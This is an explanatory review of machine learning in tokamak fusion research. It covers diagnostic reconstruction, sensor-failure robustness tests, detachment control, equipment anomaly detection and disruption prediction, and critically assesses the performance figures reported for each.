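*Control of pedestal-top electron density using RMP and gas puff at KSTAR* (2025) describes a much more limited network at the Korean tokamak KSTAR. It has only 900 adjustable parameters and replaces a single step, fitting a curve to the density measurements. The whole fitting process takes about 120 microseconds. The network supplies four coefficients for a fixed formula, so engineers know in advance what family of curves it can produce, but it provides only one profile instead of seven.

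### Estimating one diagnostic from others

Thomson scattering on DIII-D normally takes about 50 to 200 measurements per second. An ELM, a burst of heat from the plasma's edge, can begin and end between two measurements. *Multimodal Super-Resolution* (Jalalvand, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a network called Diag2Diag, built to fill these gaps. Its inputs come from magnetic probes, density lasers, receivers for the plasma's own microwave emission, and two slower diagnostics that use the heating beams. Some of these instruments take over a million readings per second.

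The team paired each Thomson laser measurement with the latest readings from the other instruments at that moment, and trained the network to predict the Thomson measurement from those readings. The trained network does not need Thomson data as input, so it can also run between laser pulses and keep working if the Thomson diagnostic fails. Kolemen, in *Artificial Intelligence for Tokamak Fusion*, gives the resulting rate as a million estimates per second.

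There are no Thomson measurements between the pulses to check these estimates against, so Jalalvand and colleagues used a shot with more than 20 nearly identical ELMs. The laser had measured each burst at a slightly different stage. The team overlaid these measurements to build a picture of one complete cycle, and the network's reconstruction of a single burst matched it closely. This is good evidence for that shot, but, as they point out, the network would be most useful in shots with irregular ELMs, where no one can build such a picture.

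Jalalvand and colleagues then applied the method to an open question about how to suppress ELMs. Coils outside the plasma can stop the bursts by slightly distorting the magnetic field, and the leading theory is that the distortion creates magnetic islands near the edge, which flatten the temperature and density there. The reconstructed signal showed flattening in the two places where the theory predicts islands, though the density in one of them did not evolve quite as simulated. They call this new diagnostic evidence for the theory. The evidence is weaker than a direct measurement, because all the fast changes in the signal come from the other instruments, and the network converts them into temperatures and densities using relationships it learned at the moments when the laser fired.

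*FusionMAE* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to most of a machine's instruments, using one network trained on 88 channels of data from the HL-3 tokamak. The network compresses 10 milliseconds of readings into 256 numbers, then uses them to estimate all 88 channels. During training, the program hid a random quarter of the channels, so the network had to infer the hidden readings from the visible ones.

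Yang and colleagues report that FusionMAE can infer missing data with "96.7% reliability". This figure is the average correlation between the hidden signals and their reconstructions, not the percentage of reconstructions that are correct. Correlation measures how closely two signals rise and fall together, so a reconstruction that was always twice the true value would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

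The average also gives a lot of weight to channels that are easy to reconstruct. Of the 88 channels, 41 are magnetic pick-up coils arranged around the plasma. Hiding a quarter of the channels at random leaves about 30 of these coils in place, and neighbouring coils measure similar fields. The coils gave valid data in 99.8 percent of shots. Reconstruction matters more for electron temperature and density, which were available in only 57 and 64 percent of shots, but these make up only four of the 88 channels.

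FusionMAE's errors grow slowly as more channels go missing, then quickly once about half are gone. When every input is hidden, it returns each channel's average from the training data, so it produces a full set of readings that look ordinary but contain no information about the plasma in the machine.

### Why a reconstructed signal is not an independent measurement

A reconstructed signal comes entirely from the other sensors and from patterns in past data, so it adds no new information about the present plasma. If one of those sensors is wrong, the reconstruction may be wrong too.

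Suppose sensors A and B measure the same quantity, whose true value is 100, and a network reconstructs a third reading as

$$C = 0.8A + 0.2B$$

If A drifts to 110, C becomes 108. A protection system that takes the middle of the three readings would use 108, and B, the only correct reading, would look faulty. With a real third sensor, the middle reading would still be 100.

Kolemen proposes synthetic signals as a cheap way to make diagnostics more reliable in ITER and later machines. This could work well for control, since an approximate profile is often better than none. But a synthetic signal should not count as one of the separate sensors that a protection system requires.

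Reconstruction can help find faults if it leaves out the sensor under test. An engineer can predict that sensor's reading from all the other data and compare the prediction with the actual reading. A large difference may mean that the sensor has failed, or that the plasma has entered a state unlike the training data, and the engineer needs other evidence to tell which.

Sometimes the link between sensors is a law of physics, which makes a reconstruction much easier to trust. Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak at MIT, lost its main sensor for the plasma current during its final year. The operators calculated the current from the smaller pick-up coils around the plasma instead, using Ampère's law:

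$$I_p = \frac{1}{\mu_0}\oint B_p \, dl$$

Here $B_p$ is the magnetic field along a loop around the plasma's cross-section, $dl$ is a short piece of that loop, and $\mu_0$ is a constant. In *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026), the MIT physicist Robert Granetz reports that just as many disruptions were correctly predicted with the substitute. Ampère's law holds in every plasma, including kinds the machine has never produced, but the calculation still needs working pick-up coils.

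### Finding the magnetic surfaces without magnetic sensors

A power plant could lose many of its magnetic sensors at once. Neutrons from the fusion reactions create small false voltages in the sensors and their cables. The sensors respond to changes in the magnetic field, so the electronics must add up their signals over time to measure the field, and these false voltages add up too. In a long pulse, the accumulated error can exceed the signal. Neutrons also gradually change the sensor materials.

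Nakkina, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *The Fusion Equilibrium Challenge*, set up a public competition on this problem. Entrants receive the currents in the machine's coils and the electron temperature and density from Thomson scattering. From these, their models must produce a map of the magnetic surfaces on a grid of 65 by 65 points. The data cover roughly 9,000 shots from DIII-D and 2,400 from MAST. The score is

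$$S = 0.55\,R_\psi^2 + 0.15\,R_s^2 + 0.10\,(1-D) + 0.20\,C$$

$R_\psi^2$ measures how well the map matches the reference, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. $R_s^2$ does the same for the twist of the field lines near the edge and a measure of the plasma pressure, neither of which the map can supply. $D$ is the error in the position of the plasma's edge, relative to the size of the machine. $C$ compares quantities such as volume and elongation, which the organisers' software calculates from the submitted map. An entrant therefore cannot earn those points with a separate network that predicts the shape but contradicts the map.

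One prize is for the best score on DIII-D, and the other is for the model that keeps the most of its DIII-D score on MAST without training on MAST data. A simple baseline's similarity to the reference maps, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.83 on DIII-D to 0.10 on MAST. The baseline matched the two machines' coils in alphabetical order, so a MAST coil could be treated as a DIII-D coil with quite a different position and purpose. The drop shows that careless transfer fails, but not how well a model that uses the coils' actual positions would do. The organisers planned to present the results in December 2026.

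Even a winning model would leave a power plant with two problems. First, the released data include the plasma current, which machines usually measure with a magnetic sensor, so a model that uses it still depends partly on magnetic sensors. Second, the reference maps come from EFIT, a standard reconstruction program that relies on magnetic sensors, so a new plant would have to collect its training maps while those sensors still worked, or rely on a model from another machine.

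In the nearer term, Nakkina and colleagues see the learned map as a backup that could guide the plasma to a safe shutdown if magnetic sensors fail on a present-day tokamak. They warn against relying on such a model without an estimate of its uncertainty.

### A camera that controls the gas

An experiment on DIII-D used a learned estimate to control an actuator directly. It concerned the divertor, the part of a tokamak that receives the plasma's exhaust. Magnetic field lines just outside the plasma's edge carry escaping heat and particles to armoured plates, usually at the bottom of the machine. The plasma's edge crosses itself at the X-point, above the plates, and the exhaust lands at the strike point. In a large machine, this narrow stream could erode the plates, so operators inject gas to cool it. With enough gas, light and collisions spread out most of the energy before it reaches the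 plates, a state called detachment.

As the exhaust cools, the glow from carbon in the plasma moves up from the plate towards the X-point. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Compliant AI for Fusion*, used a camera to track this glow and a controller to adjust the flow of deuterium gas. To prepare the training data, they took 3,500 images in which a slow calculation had already located the light in the plasma's cross-section, and computed the average height of the glow in each. They then fitted a model that estimates this height, $Z_E$, directly from a camera image:

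$$Z_E = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} I_{ij}$$

$I_{ij}$ is the brightness of one pixel and $w_{ij}$ is its learned weight. The model is a single weighted sum, unlike a neural network with several layers, so anyone can display the weights as a picture and see which parts of the image affect the result.

The controller works with the height of the glow relative to the X-point, $Z_X$, and the strike point, $Z_S$:

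$$DZ = 1 - \frac{Z_X - Z_E}{Z_X - Z_S}$$

DZ is 0 when the glow is at the plate and 1 when it reaches the X-point. If the X-point is 20 centimetres above the plate and the glow is at 15 centimetres, DZ is 0.75. When DZ is below its target, the controller adds gas.

In the first experiments, the estimate was wrong because the live images had gone through different background subtraction from the archived training images, which changed their pattern of brightness. A weighted sum is very sensitive to such changes. If every pixel becomes 20 percent brighter, $Z_E$ changes by 20 percent, even though the glow has not moved. In shot 200977, DZ climbed well above 1, which would put most of the glow above the X-point, so the controller was adjusting the gas in response to a false position. The team then altered the training images to match the live camera's brightness and refitted the model.

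With the new model, DZ in shot 201081 differed from its target by 5.87 percent on average. The average falls to 2.04 percent after allowing for the response delay and counting only from the first detachment, and the paper's headline figure of 2 percent is based on this adjusted value. Both averages compare the target with the controller's own estimate, so they would not reveal a bias in that estimate. Measurements from other instruments are better evidence that the exhaust detached. Lasers showed the electron temperature near the plate falling from roughly 230,000 to 35,000 degrees, and an infrared camera showed the heat reaching the plate dropping to 0.55 megawatts per square metre.

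Shot 201085 exposed a second weakness. The controller was holding DZ near 1, which should have meant that the exhaust had detached, but the infrared camera showed that a lot of heat was still reaching the plate. When the operators moved the plasma about 10 centimetres sideways, the glow fell on different pixels and DZ dropped from 1.0 to 0.45. The controller added gas in response until DZ overshot the target. The extra gas happened to reduce the excess heat on the plate.

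The opposite error would have been worse, because a falsely high DZ leads the controller to cut the gas while the plate is still hot. Too much gas cools the plasma, raises its density and can bring on a disruption. In both cases, the danger is to the machine and its operating time. Gas takes about 200 milliseconds to have an effect, so the controller cannot quickly undo a mistake.

After the experiments, Chen and colleagues made the model insensitive to overall brightness and added a correction for the plasma's sideways position. They fitted the correction to shot 201085 and checked it on recordings of other shots from the same campaign, but did not report using it to control a plasma. They argue that regulators will find a simple model easier to accept. The model's simplicity makes both errors easy to explain afterwards, but it did not prevent them.

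A later project turns similar camera estimates into searchable labels for past shots. In *Tokamak-SI*, Chen, Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared the labels with laser temperature measurements in 23 shots. In about 95 percent of comparisons between an attached and a detached moment, the two methods agreed on which was which. The project has no independent record of when detachment occurred, and its main risk, according to the paper, is that people will trust such labels too much.

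### A common test for plasma models

These systems are hard to compare because they use different machines, data and measures of success. *TOKAMARK* (Rousseau, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides a shared set of tests, with 39 signals from 11,573 MAST shots. Its 14 tasks range from reconstructing the plasma's present shape to forecasting signs of a disruption 100 milliseconds ahead. The data keep their natural gaps, such as those left by instruments that started late or recorded nothing.

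Rousseau and colleagues measured each model's error relative to the normal variation of the signal, so 0 is perfect and an error near 1 is about as large as that variation. They split the data in two ways. One put shots into the training and test sets at random. The other kept the last two experimental campaigns for testing, which is closer to how an operator would use a model. These are the results for a network that they trained separately on each task:

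| Task | Error, random split | Error, last two campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma edge, now | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Map of magnetic surfaces, now | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Plasma current, up to 100 ms ahead | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Plasma shape, up to 100 ms ahead | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| X-ray emission, up to 100 ms ahead | 0.23 | 1.18 |

For X-ray emission in the later campaigns, assuming that the signal would stay the same gave an error of 0.16, far lower than the network's 1.18. Rousseau and colleagues suggest that recalibrated sensors may be the cause. If so, this is the same kind of problem as the change in camera brightness on DIII-D, and a random split would have hidden it.

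In *TokaMind*, Boschi, Ordonez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) present a foundation model for MAST and test it on TokaMark. A foundation model is one large network that learns general patterns from many kinds of data and can then be adapted to many tasks. According to Gupta, they recognise missing channels as a problem for practical use but do not measure how much the gaps worsen the predictions.

### Sensor failure just before a disruption

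Gupta, an independent researcher, measured this effect for four other models in July 2026. The task, taken from TokaMark, was to predict the plasma current 100 milliseconds ahead from the previous 150 milliseconds of data. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, received only summary numbers such as each signal's average, slope and last value. The other three models received the signals over time. The LSTM reads them in order and keeps a running summary, the transformer compares all the moments with one another, and the convolutional network slides small filters along each signal.

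The models trained on data without artificial damage. Gupta then damaged the test data in six ways:

- deleting individual readings at random;
- deleting whole channels at random;
- removing each category of sensor in turn;
- deleting a block of time from every channel;
- removing related sensors together, as when a shared piece of hardware fails;
- deleting the last part of the 150 milliseconds, to imitate sensors failing as a disruption approaches.

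Zeros replaced the deleted values. This is a harsh test because a network cannot distinguish a missing reading from a real zero unless it has learned to do so.

The type of damage mattered a great deal. Deleting half of all readings at random raised the LSTM's error by 57 percent, but filling each gap with the last valid reading removed almost all of that increase. Losing the first 60 percent of the time window made no difference to the LSTM, while losing the last 20 percent more than tripled its error because its prediction relied heavily on the latest readings.

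Gupta also tested the models as disruption alarms. An alarm went off when the predicted current fell below a set fraction of its average for the shot. The true positive rate is the share of disruptions preceded by an alarm.

| Model | Rise in error when the last part is missing | True positive rate, undamaged data | True positive rate, last quarter missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 8 to 37% | 40% | not reported |
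| LSTM | 212% | 52% | 0% |
| Transformer | 143 to 205% | 48% | 8% |
| Convolutional network | 68 to 168% | 60% | 46% |

The 212 percent for the LSTM and the maximum of 37 percent for XGBoost cannot be compared fairly, because Gupta deleted actual readings for the LSTM but altered only a few summary numbers, such as the slope and last value, for XGBoost. Gupta acknowledges that this probably understates the damage to XGBoost. XGBoost was also not robust in general, since its error rose by 145 percent, far more than the LSTM's, when half of the readings were missing at random.

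With a quarter of the data missing, the LSTM's true positive rate rose from 0 to 100 percent when Gupta replaced the missing readings with each channel's average from the training data. Gupta calls this a recovery and recommends testing the method for alarms. The result is surprising because the LSTM caught only 52 percent of disruptions with undamaged data, and losing a quarter of the data should not make it better. In a related test, with half of the readings at the end missing, filling the gaps the same way made the forecasts of the current less accurate.

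More likely, the repaired data triggered alarms regardless of what the plasma was doing. All 50 test shots ended in a disruption, so an alarm that went off in every shot would also have scored 100 percent. Without uneventful shots, no one can calculate the false alarm rate, the share of such shots that trigger an alarm. Gupta states this limitation and reports that the alarm thresholds were tuned on the test shots. Until someone repeats the test with uneventful shots, there is no good reason to think that filling in averages repairs the alarm.

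The study is small in other ways. Its only author, Gupta, trained each model once, on 200 of the 9,270 available training shots. Gupta argues that the relative effects of sensor failure depend on a model's design and not on the amount of training data, but did not test this. The alarms also gave little warning to begin with, averaging 12 to 15 milliseconds, while Gupta says ITER needs 50 to 100. It is also unclear how often sensors fail just before a disruption. In the 300 MAST shots Gupta examined, the gaps were mostly at the start, and feedback from Granetz suggests that on other machines sensors more often fail after a disruption has begun.

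The LSTM's collapse is still a useful warning about networks that have never trained with missing data. Training for both RTCAKENN and FusionMAE included missing data, and Gupta recommends going further by marking missing channels so that a network can distinguish them from real zeros. Gupta also recommends separate backup hardware for the plasma current and coil current signals, which mattered most in the tests.

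## How does machine learning find faults in the machine itself?

A tokamak's magnets, power supplies, heating systems and wall have their own sensors, separate from the diagnostics that measure the plasma. Engineers use machine learning to search these sensors' readings for early signs of damage. They often use anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal data look like and flags departures from them. This can catch faults that a fixed alarm limit misses, though few studies have tested it on real faults. The main risks of a missed fault are damaged equipment and lost operating time.

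### Why fixed limits miss faults

A fixed limit on a sensor has to allow for the most demanding normal pulse, so a fault during a gentler pulse can produce readings well below that limit. Other faults show up only in the relationship between channels. For example, a power supply's voltage might be within its normal range but wrong for the command the supply has just received.

ITER expects to monitor thousands of engineering channels, far too many for people to inspect by eye. Tightening the alarm limits on all of them would not help much, because even rare false alarms would add up. If 5,000 channels each gave a false alarm in one pulse out of 1,000, operators would get an average of five false alarms per pulse.

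The basic wall protection system on the French tokamak WEST compares infrared temperature readings with limits in fixed regions of each camera image. Mitteau, Aumeunier and colleagues explain in *WEST advanced wall protection achievements toward long pulse operation* (2025) that staff often have to redraw these regions by hand because the camera's view shifts. A reflection or a hot chip of material passing through a region can also set off a false alarm.

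### How anomaly detection works

Engineers first train a model on pulses they believe were normal. Some models compress the signals into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. Because such a model has trained only on normal pulses, it tends to reconstruct abnormal ones badly. Other models predict one signal from the rest, for example the temperature of a magnet's cooling water from the current in the magnet. In both cases, a simple anomaly score is

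$$a = \frac{|x-\hat{x}|}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the measured value, $\hat{x}$ is the model's value and $\sigma$ is the model's typical error on normal pulses. An alarm goes off when $a$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose the cooling water has a fixed limit of 60 °C, the model's typical error is 1 °C and the threshold is 4:

| Pulse | Predicted | Measured | Score | Fixed limit | Learned model |
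|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, healthy | 30 °C | 31 °C | 1 | no alarm | no alarm |
| Short, pipe partly blocked | 30 °C | 38 °C | 8 | no alarm | alarm |
| Long, healthy | 55 °C | 56 °C | 1 | no alarm | no alarm |

Engineers choose the threshold by running the model on normal pulses it has not seen and counting the false alarms at each setting. Estimating the share of real faults the model detects is harder because examples are rare. A high score does not identify the cause, which could be a damaged part, a broken sensor or a new kind of experiment. Researchers have applied the same method to disruption warnings.

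### ITER's Tokamak Systems Monitor

ITER is developing the Tokamak Systems Monitor, software to give operators an overall view of the machine's engineering health. Its anomaly detection module has two algorithms so far. Neither has been used in the conditions it is meant for, because ITER has not yet run a plasma.

The first algorithm checks gyrotrons, the devices that generate microwaves for heating. Inside each one, a beam of electrons produces the microwaves and then hits a metal collector, which carries many temperature sensors. After a pulse, the software summarises each sensor's readings as statistics so that it can compare pulses of different lengths. It then reduces these statistics to a few dimensions and looks for dense groups of similar pulses. It treats any pulse outside these groups as an anomaly. The analysis takes about 15 seconds on one processor core.

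A second algorithm also found more than 90 percent of the anomalies. This makes it less likely that they are a quirk of one method, but it does not establish that they were faults, because nobody had labelled the pulses as healthy or faulty. If a fault keeps recurring, the faulty pulses form a dense group of their own, and an engineer has to recognise that this group is a problem and not a new way of operating.

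The second algorithm monitors the magnets' power supplies during a pulse. A physics simulation calculates the voltage that each supply should produce in response to its commands. A neural network learns how measured voltages normally differ from this calculation, and its anomaly score is

$$a = -\log p(v \mid s, c)$$

Here $p$ is the probability density the network assigns to the measured voltages $v$, given the simulated voltages $s$ and the commands $c$. A less likely measurement gets a higher score. The network can also run in reverse to produce a range of likely voltages, so an operator can see how far off the measured voltage is.

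No measured voltages from ITER's supplies were available, so the engineers made substitutes by distorting the simulated voltages and adding noise. They then inserted a small deviation into the voltage for one coil. The difference between the substitute and simulated voltages increased, but not enough for a simple limit to separate it from normal variation. The network's score had a clear peak at the time of the deviation. The engineers reported no true positive or false alarm rate for this demonstration with artificial data.

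The monitor only warns operators and does not replace ITER's protection systems. If it misses a fault, those systems still work, and a false alarm mostly wastes some of an engineer's time. The plan is to have experts review the warnings and to use their judgements in later changes to thresholds and models.

### Looking for damage inside JET

Robots carried cameras into JET to photograph the inside of the vessel, and people searched the images for damage, which was slow and error-prone. *Combining object detection with generative adversarial networks for in-component anomaly detection* (Skilton and Gao, 2020) describes software meant to automate part of this search. One network found individual components in an image, and a second redrew each component as it would normally look. The software then compared the photograph with the redrawn version.

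On 64 normal and 28 abnormal test images, the best version was right about 80 percent of the time, only about 10 points better than labelling every image as normal. It caught 75 percent of the abnormal images, but about a third of its alarms were false. The method also tends to miss small anomalies, because the score adds up differences across the whole image.

The test did little to show whether the network can find cracks or melted metal, because "normal" training images were those without maintenance equipment or other foreign objects. The network was therefore mainly learning to detect objects that did not belong in the vessel. Skilton and Gao suggest using the scores to decide which images a person should examine first, a task where false alarms matter less.

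### Hot spots and electric arcs at WEST

Many of WEST's wall components are water-cooled, and overheating can damage the cooling circuit. In a lecture on WEST's infrared system, *(Real-time) Image processing using machine learning and artificial intelligence* (2025), Grelier explains that a specialist has about ten minutes between pulses to review the films from ten cameras. WEST therefore uses learned detectors, some during pulses and others afterwards. Most were trained on labelled examples of particular events, so they are not strictly anomaly detectors and may miss a kind of fault that nobody has labelled.

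The general detector of hot spots and other thermal events was trained and tested on 123,740 labelled images from 118 films. In testing, it found 56 percent of the events, and 61 percent of its detections were correct. For cameras viewing the divertor, where the plasma's exhaust lands, both figures were about 40 percent. Infrared images of a metal wall are hard to interpret because shiny surfaces reflect heat from elsewhere.

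A narrower detector detects electric arcs on the antennas that send radio waves into the plasma. At a threshold of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, it found 98 percent of the arcs in its test images with no false alarms. After talking to the heating operators, the team raised the threshold to 0.998 because a false alarm would needlessly reduce the heating power. Raising the threshold can only lower the share of arcs detected, and Grelier does not report by how much. A lower threshold makes more sense for analysis between pulses, where missing an event matters more than a false alarm.

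Mitteau and colleagues also describe a language model that reads a summary of each pulse's infrared images and writes comments for the specialist. About 30 percent of its answers are wrong, and the control room uses it "with care".

WEST's last line of protection does not depend on any of these models. As a monitored region approaches its temperature limit, the control system reduces the heating power. If the temperature exceeds the maximum, a hard-wired connection ends the plasma gently. In early 2024, the hard-wired stop ended only one of 1,389 discharges, after the automatic control had failed. Mitteau and colleagues describe this as more than 99.9 percent reliability. But only 15.6 percent of discharges, or about 217, activated the automatic protection, and one failure in 217 is a reliability of about 99.5 percent.

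These figures describe the protection system as a whole, so they are not evidence that the learned detectors made WEST safer. Mitteau and colleagues believe active wall protection helped significantly with WEST's record 1,337-second plasma, but acknowledge they cannot demonstrate that it made the record possible.

### Predicting how DIII-D's coils bend

The coils that produce the DIII-D tokamak's main magnetic field carry large currents. Fields from the solenoid, the plasma and the shaping coils cross these currents and push the main coils' outer legs sideways. This movement is hard to calculate because some of the coils' turns are not bonded together and can slip, and because the metal expands as it warms. In calibration experiments at full field, the legs moved far enough to interfere mechanically with one another and cause brief electrical shorts.

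In *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science*, Rajput, Schram and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict this movement. The network uses the latest 100 time points of nine inputs, including the currents in the main coils, the solenoid and the plasma, to predict the reading of one of 25 position sensors on the coils. It does not receive earlier position readings, so it cannot simply repeat the last one.

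The team first trained a static model, whose weights stay fixed after training, on about 70 percent of a set of 1,477 shots. It was accurate on the rest of that set, but over the next 10,000 or so shot numbers its predictions were off by 22 percent on average. Its uncertainty estimates rose as the data changed, but not by enough.

Rajput and colleagues attribute the decline to maintenance, wear and new kinds of experiment. There is separate physical evidence that the coils change over time. *Misalignment of magnetic field in DIII-D assessed by post-mortem analysis of divertor targets* compares marks left by the plasma with measurements made 20 years earlier, and suggests that the main field's alignment has shifted over more than 100,000 coil pulses.

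Online learning keeps updating a model as new data arrive. After each shot, the training program adjusts the network using the true movement measured by the sensors in that shot and a few before it. This cut the average error by 80 percent, from 0.119 to 0.024 in normalised units. Because the adjustment comes only after the prediction, an abrupt change can still cause a large error on the next shot.

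The number of past shots to use is a compromise. A short memory adapts quickly to a sudden change, while a longer one suits gradual drift. The team therefore combined five models that used the last 1, 5, 20, 40 and 200 shots, from a single shot to about a week of operation. The combined prediction is

$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i \hat y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is one model's prediction and $\sigma_i$ is its uncertainty estimate. A model with twice the uncertainty of another gets a quarter of the weight. The team tested this on two periods, the later one in *Uncertainty based Online Ensemble on Non-Stationary Data for Fusion Science*, a workshop paper by Rajput, Schram and colleagues:

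| Shot numbers | One online model | Plain average of several | Weighted by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 to 160,000 | 0.0241 | 0.0226 | 0.0216 |
| After 160,000 | 0.0323 | 0.0320 | 0.0300 |

In the later period, weighting by uncertainty reduced the error by 7 percent compared with one online model and 6 percent compared with a plain average. In the earlier period, the reductions were about 10 and 4 percent. These gains are modest compared with the 80 percent from updating the model, and they require training and running several models at once. All the results come from recorded data, but the team hopes to try the method in real time at DIII-D.

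### Can an adaptive model learn a fault as normal?

A model that keeps updating may adapt to a developing fault as it does to other changes. Suppose a coil is coming loose and moves an extra 0.01 millimetres on every shot, and an alarm goes off when the measured position differs from the prediction by more than 0.2 millimetres. With a static model that was accurate before the fault, the alarm would go off on the 21st shot.

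Now suppose the model instead predicts the average position over the last $N$ shots. Once all of those shots include the fault, the difference settles at

$$r = \frac{d(N+1)}{2}$$

where $d$ is the extra movement per shot. With a memory of five shots, $r$ is only 0.03 millimetres. The alarm would never go off, even after 500 shots, when the coil had moved 5 millimetres. With a memory of 200 shots, the alarm would go off on the 22nd shot, but a fault growing ten times more slowly would escape that model too. A real network does not update in quite this way, but it faces the same problem.

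Neither version of the DIII-D study tests for this, because both measure only how closely the models predict the coil's movement, with no alarm threshold and no known faults to detect. The 80 percent reduction in error therefore does not show that online learning is better at finding faults. It could be worse, since a model that follows a fault closely will also have a low error. The team also removed shots in which a position sensor had stuck, so the results do not cover that kind of fault.

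The uncertainty estimates may not help, because they mainly reflect how unfamiliar the inputs are, and a loosening coil can move differently while the currents stay the same. *OML-AD* (2024), a paper on anomaly detection with online learning, calls a change in the inputs alone virtual drift and a change in the relationship between inputs and output real drift. A developing coil fault would be real drift, but so would a harmless change after maintenance, and the data alone may not distinguish the two.

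Never updating the model is not a good answer, because its growing errors would eventually cause constant false alarms. A compromise is to limit what can change. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024), a study of ship motors, leaves the main prediction model alone and adjusts only a single correction:

$$\tilde e_t = (y_t - \hat y_t) + \hat b_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the measured temperature, $\hat y_t$ is the prediction and $\hat b_t$ is the correction for drift. The correction could still hide a slow fault, but engineers could plot $\hat b_t$ and set a limit on it. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes a system that adds new patterns to its record of normal behaviour in a separate step from scoring. At a tokamak, an engineer could approve each addition during that step.

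As another safeguard, operators could keep an old, static copy of the model running next to the adaptive one and investigate when their outputs diverge. Researchers could test all of these options on DIII-D's existing recordings by adding an artificial, slowly growing movement to the coil data and counting how many shots pass before each model raises an alarm.

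## How well can machine learning predict disruptions?

On machines with plenty of past shots, the best learned predictors catch more than 90 percent of disruptions and raise false alarms in a few percent of uneventful shots. They tend to do worse on shots unlike their training data. In a live test on the Chinese tokamak EXL-50U, published in August 2026, a predictor caught 82 percent of disruptions. ITER will need a predictor that catches about 95 to 99 percent at full power. Whether a score is good enough also depends on what the alarm triggers, how much warning it gives and how often the plasma disrupts.

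### What an alarm sets off

A control system can respond to a warning in three ways. It can steer the plasma back to safer conditions and continue the shot. It can end the shot early by lowering the current in a controlled way. If it is too late for either, it can fire a mitigation system, which ends the plasma at once but spreads the heat and limits the forces. De Vries, Pautasso and colleagues (2016), in *Requirements for Triggering the ITER Disruption Mitigation System*, describe firing this system as a "balanced decision" that control can no longer prevent the disruption.

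Steering usually needs the most time. *Design of the ITER Plasma Control System for Disruption Prevention and Mitigation* (Humphreys, Ambrosino and colleagues, 2020) sketches a scheme for vertical displacement events. With more than four seconds' warning, the controller gives vertical stability more weight relative to the requested shape. If the stability margin keeps shrinking, it overrides the requested shape and reduces the plasma's height. The last alarm comes at least two seconds before the plasma escapes. These times are illustrative, and the slides present personal views, not ITER policy. Smaller machines can sometimes act faster. A predictor on J-TEXT closes the gas valve when the density is heading for its limit, with an average warning of about 40 milliseconds. A controlled shutdown of a large plasma also takes seconds, because the current and stored energy have to fall gradually.

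Mitigation needs only milliseconds of warning, and JET's gas injection system needed 10. ITER will instead use shattered pellet injection, which researchers first tested on DIII-D in 2009 to get material deeper into the plasma and respond faster (*Evolution of SPI-induced disruptions in ASDEX Upgrade*, 2026). An injector launches a pellet of frozen hydrogen, usually with some neon, at several hundred metres per second, and a shattering unit breaks it up as it enters the vessel (*Reduced kinetic modelling of shattered pellet injection in ASDEX Upgrade*, 2024). At 300 metres per second, a pellet travels three metres in 10 milliseconds.

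*The ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (Lehnen, 2021) presents a design with 27 injectors and pellets 28.5 millimetres wide and 57 millimetres long. In one firing scheme, hydrogen pellets cool the plasma gently before neon is injected, which takes longer than a single injection. As mentioned earlier, Gupta puts the warning ITER needs at 50 to 100 milliseconds.

### What ITER requires

*Plasma disruption management in ITER* (Lehnen, 2016) sets targets for the highest currents and energies. Only about 1 percent of shots should disrupt, and mitigation should work for about 95 percent of thermal quenches and 99 percent of current quenches. This would leave one unmitigated thermal quench in 2,000 shots and one unmitigated current quench in 10,000.

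Other sources state the requirement differently. *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques in tokamak plasmas* (Vega, Murari and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser limit, with under 5 percent of shots disrupting at 15 million amperes. In slides from 2021, Lehnen is stricter about the current quench and asks for "100% reliability" at 15 million amperes.

The 95 percent target covers the whole chain from sensor to pellet. If the injectors worked 98 percent of the time, the predictor would have to catch 97 percent of disruptions early enough. The target for current quenches can be higher because the system can also respond to a detector, which looks for disruptions that have already begun. By then it may be too late to soften the thermal quench, but the current quench on ITER should last at least 50 milliseconds, so neon can still help.

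Lehnen also proposed a disruption budget, which would track how much component life each disruption uses up through heat and forces. Staff would change the experimental plan if the total rose too quickly. In *Required R&D in existing fusion facilities*, Loarte, de Vries and colleagues (2025) want experiments to establish which unmitigated disruptions ITER could survive without melting its wall. They still list reliable detection, prediction with little retraining, and active avoidance as research needed on other tokamaks.

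### From threshold rules to neural networks

Early systems at JET and ASDEX Upgrade compared a few signals with fixed limits, such as the size of a locked mode or the radiated power. Another common limit is the Greenwald density, an empirical estimate of the highest density a plasma can sustain:

$$n_G = \frac{I_p}{\pi a^2}$$

Here $I_p$ is the plasma current in millions of amperes, $a$ is half the plasma's width in metres, and $n_G$ is in units of $10^{20}$ electrons per cubic metre. When a signal crossed its limit, the system ended the shot or injected gas. These rules are easy to understand, but each uses only one signal or ratio, and many disruptions develop through a combination of changes.

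JET's predictor APODIS combined signals using support vector machines, which treat each moment of a shot as a point in a space with one dimension per input, then find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between disruptive and safe points. APODIS ran in JET's real-time network after the tokamak got its metal wall. According to Vega and colleagues, it caught more than 98 percent of disruptions, with a false alarm rate under 2 percent and an average warning of hundreds of milliseconds.

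DIII-D predicts disruptions with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the signals. The trees' combined vote gives the probability of a disruption. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this predictor achieved warning times of several hundred milliseconds over more than 900 shots. Rea reports that the predictor runs in under 200 microseconds, including the calculation of how much each signal contributed to the result, and that it has triggered fast shutdowns and gas injection during experiments.

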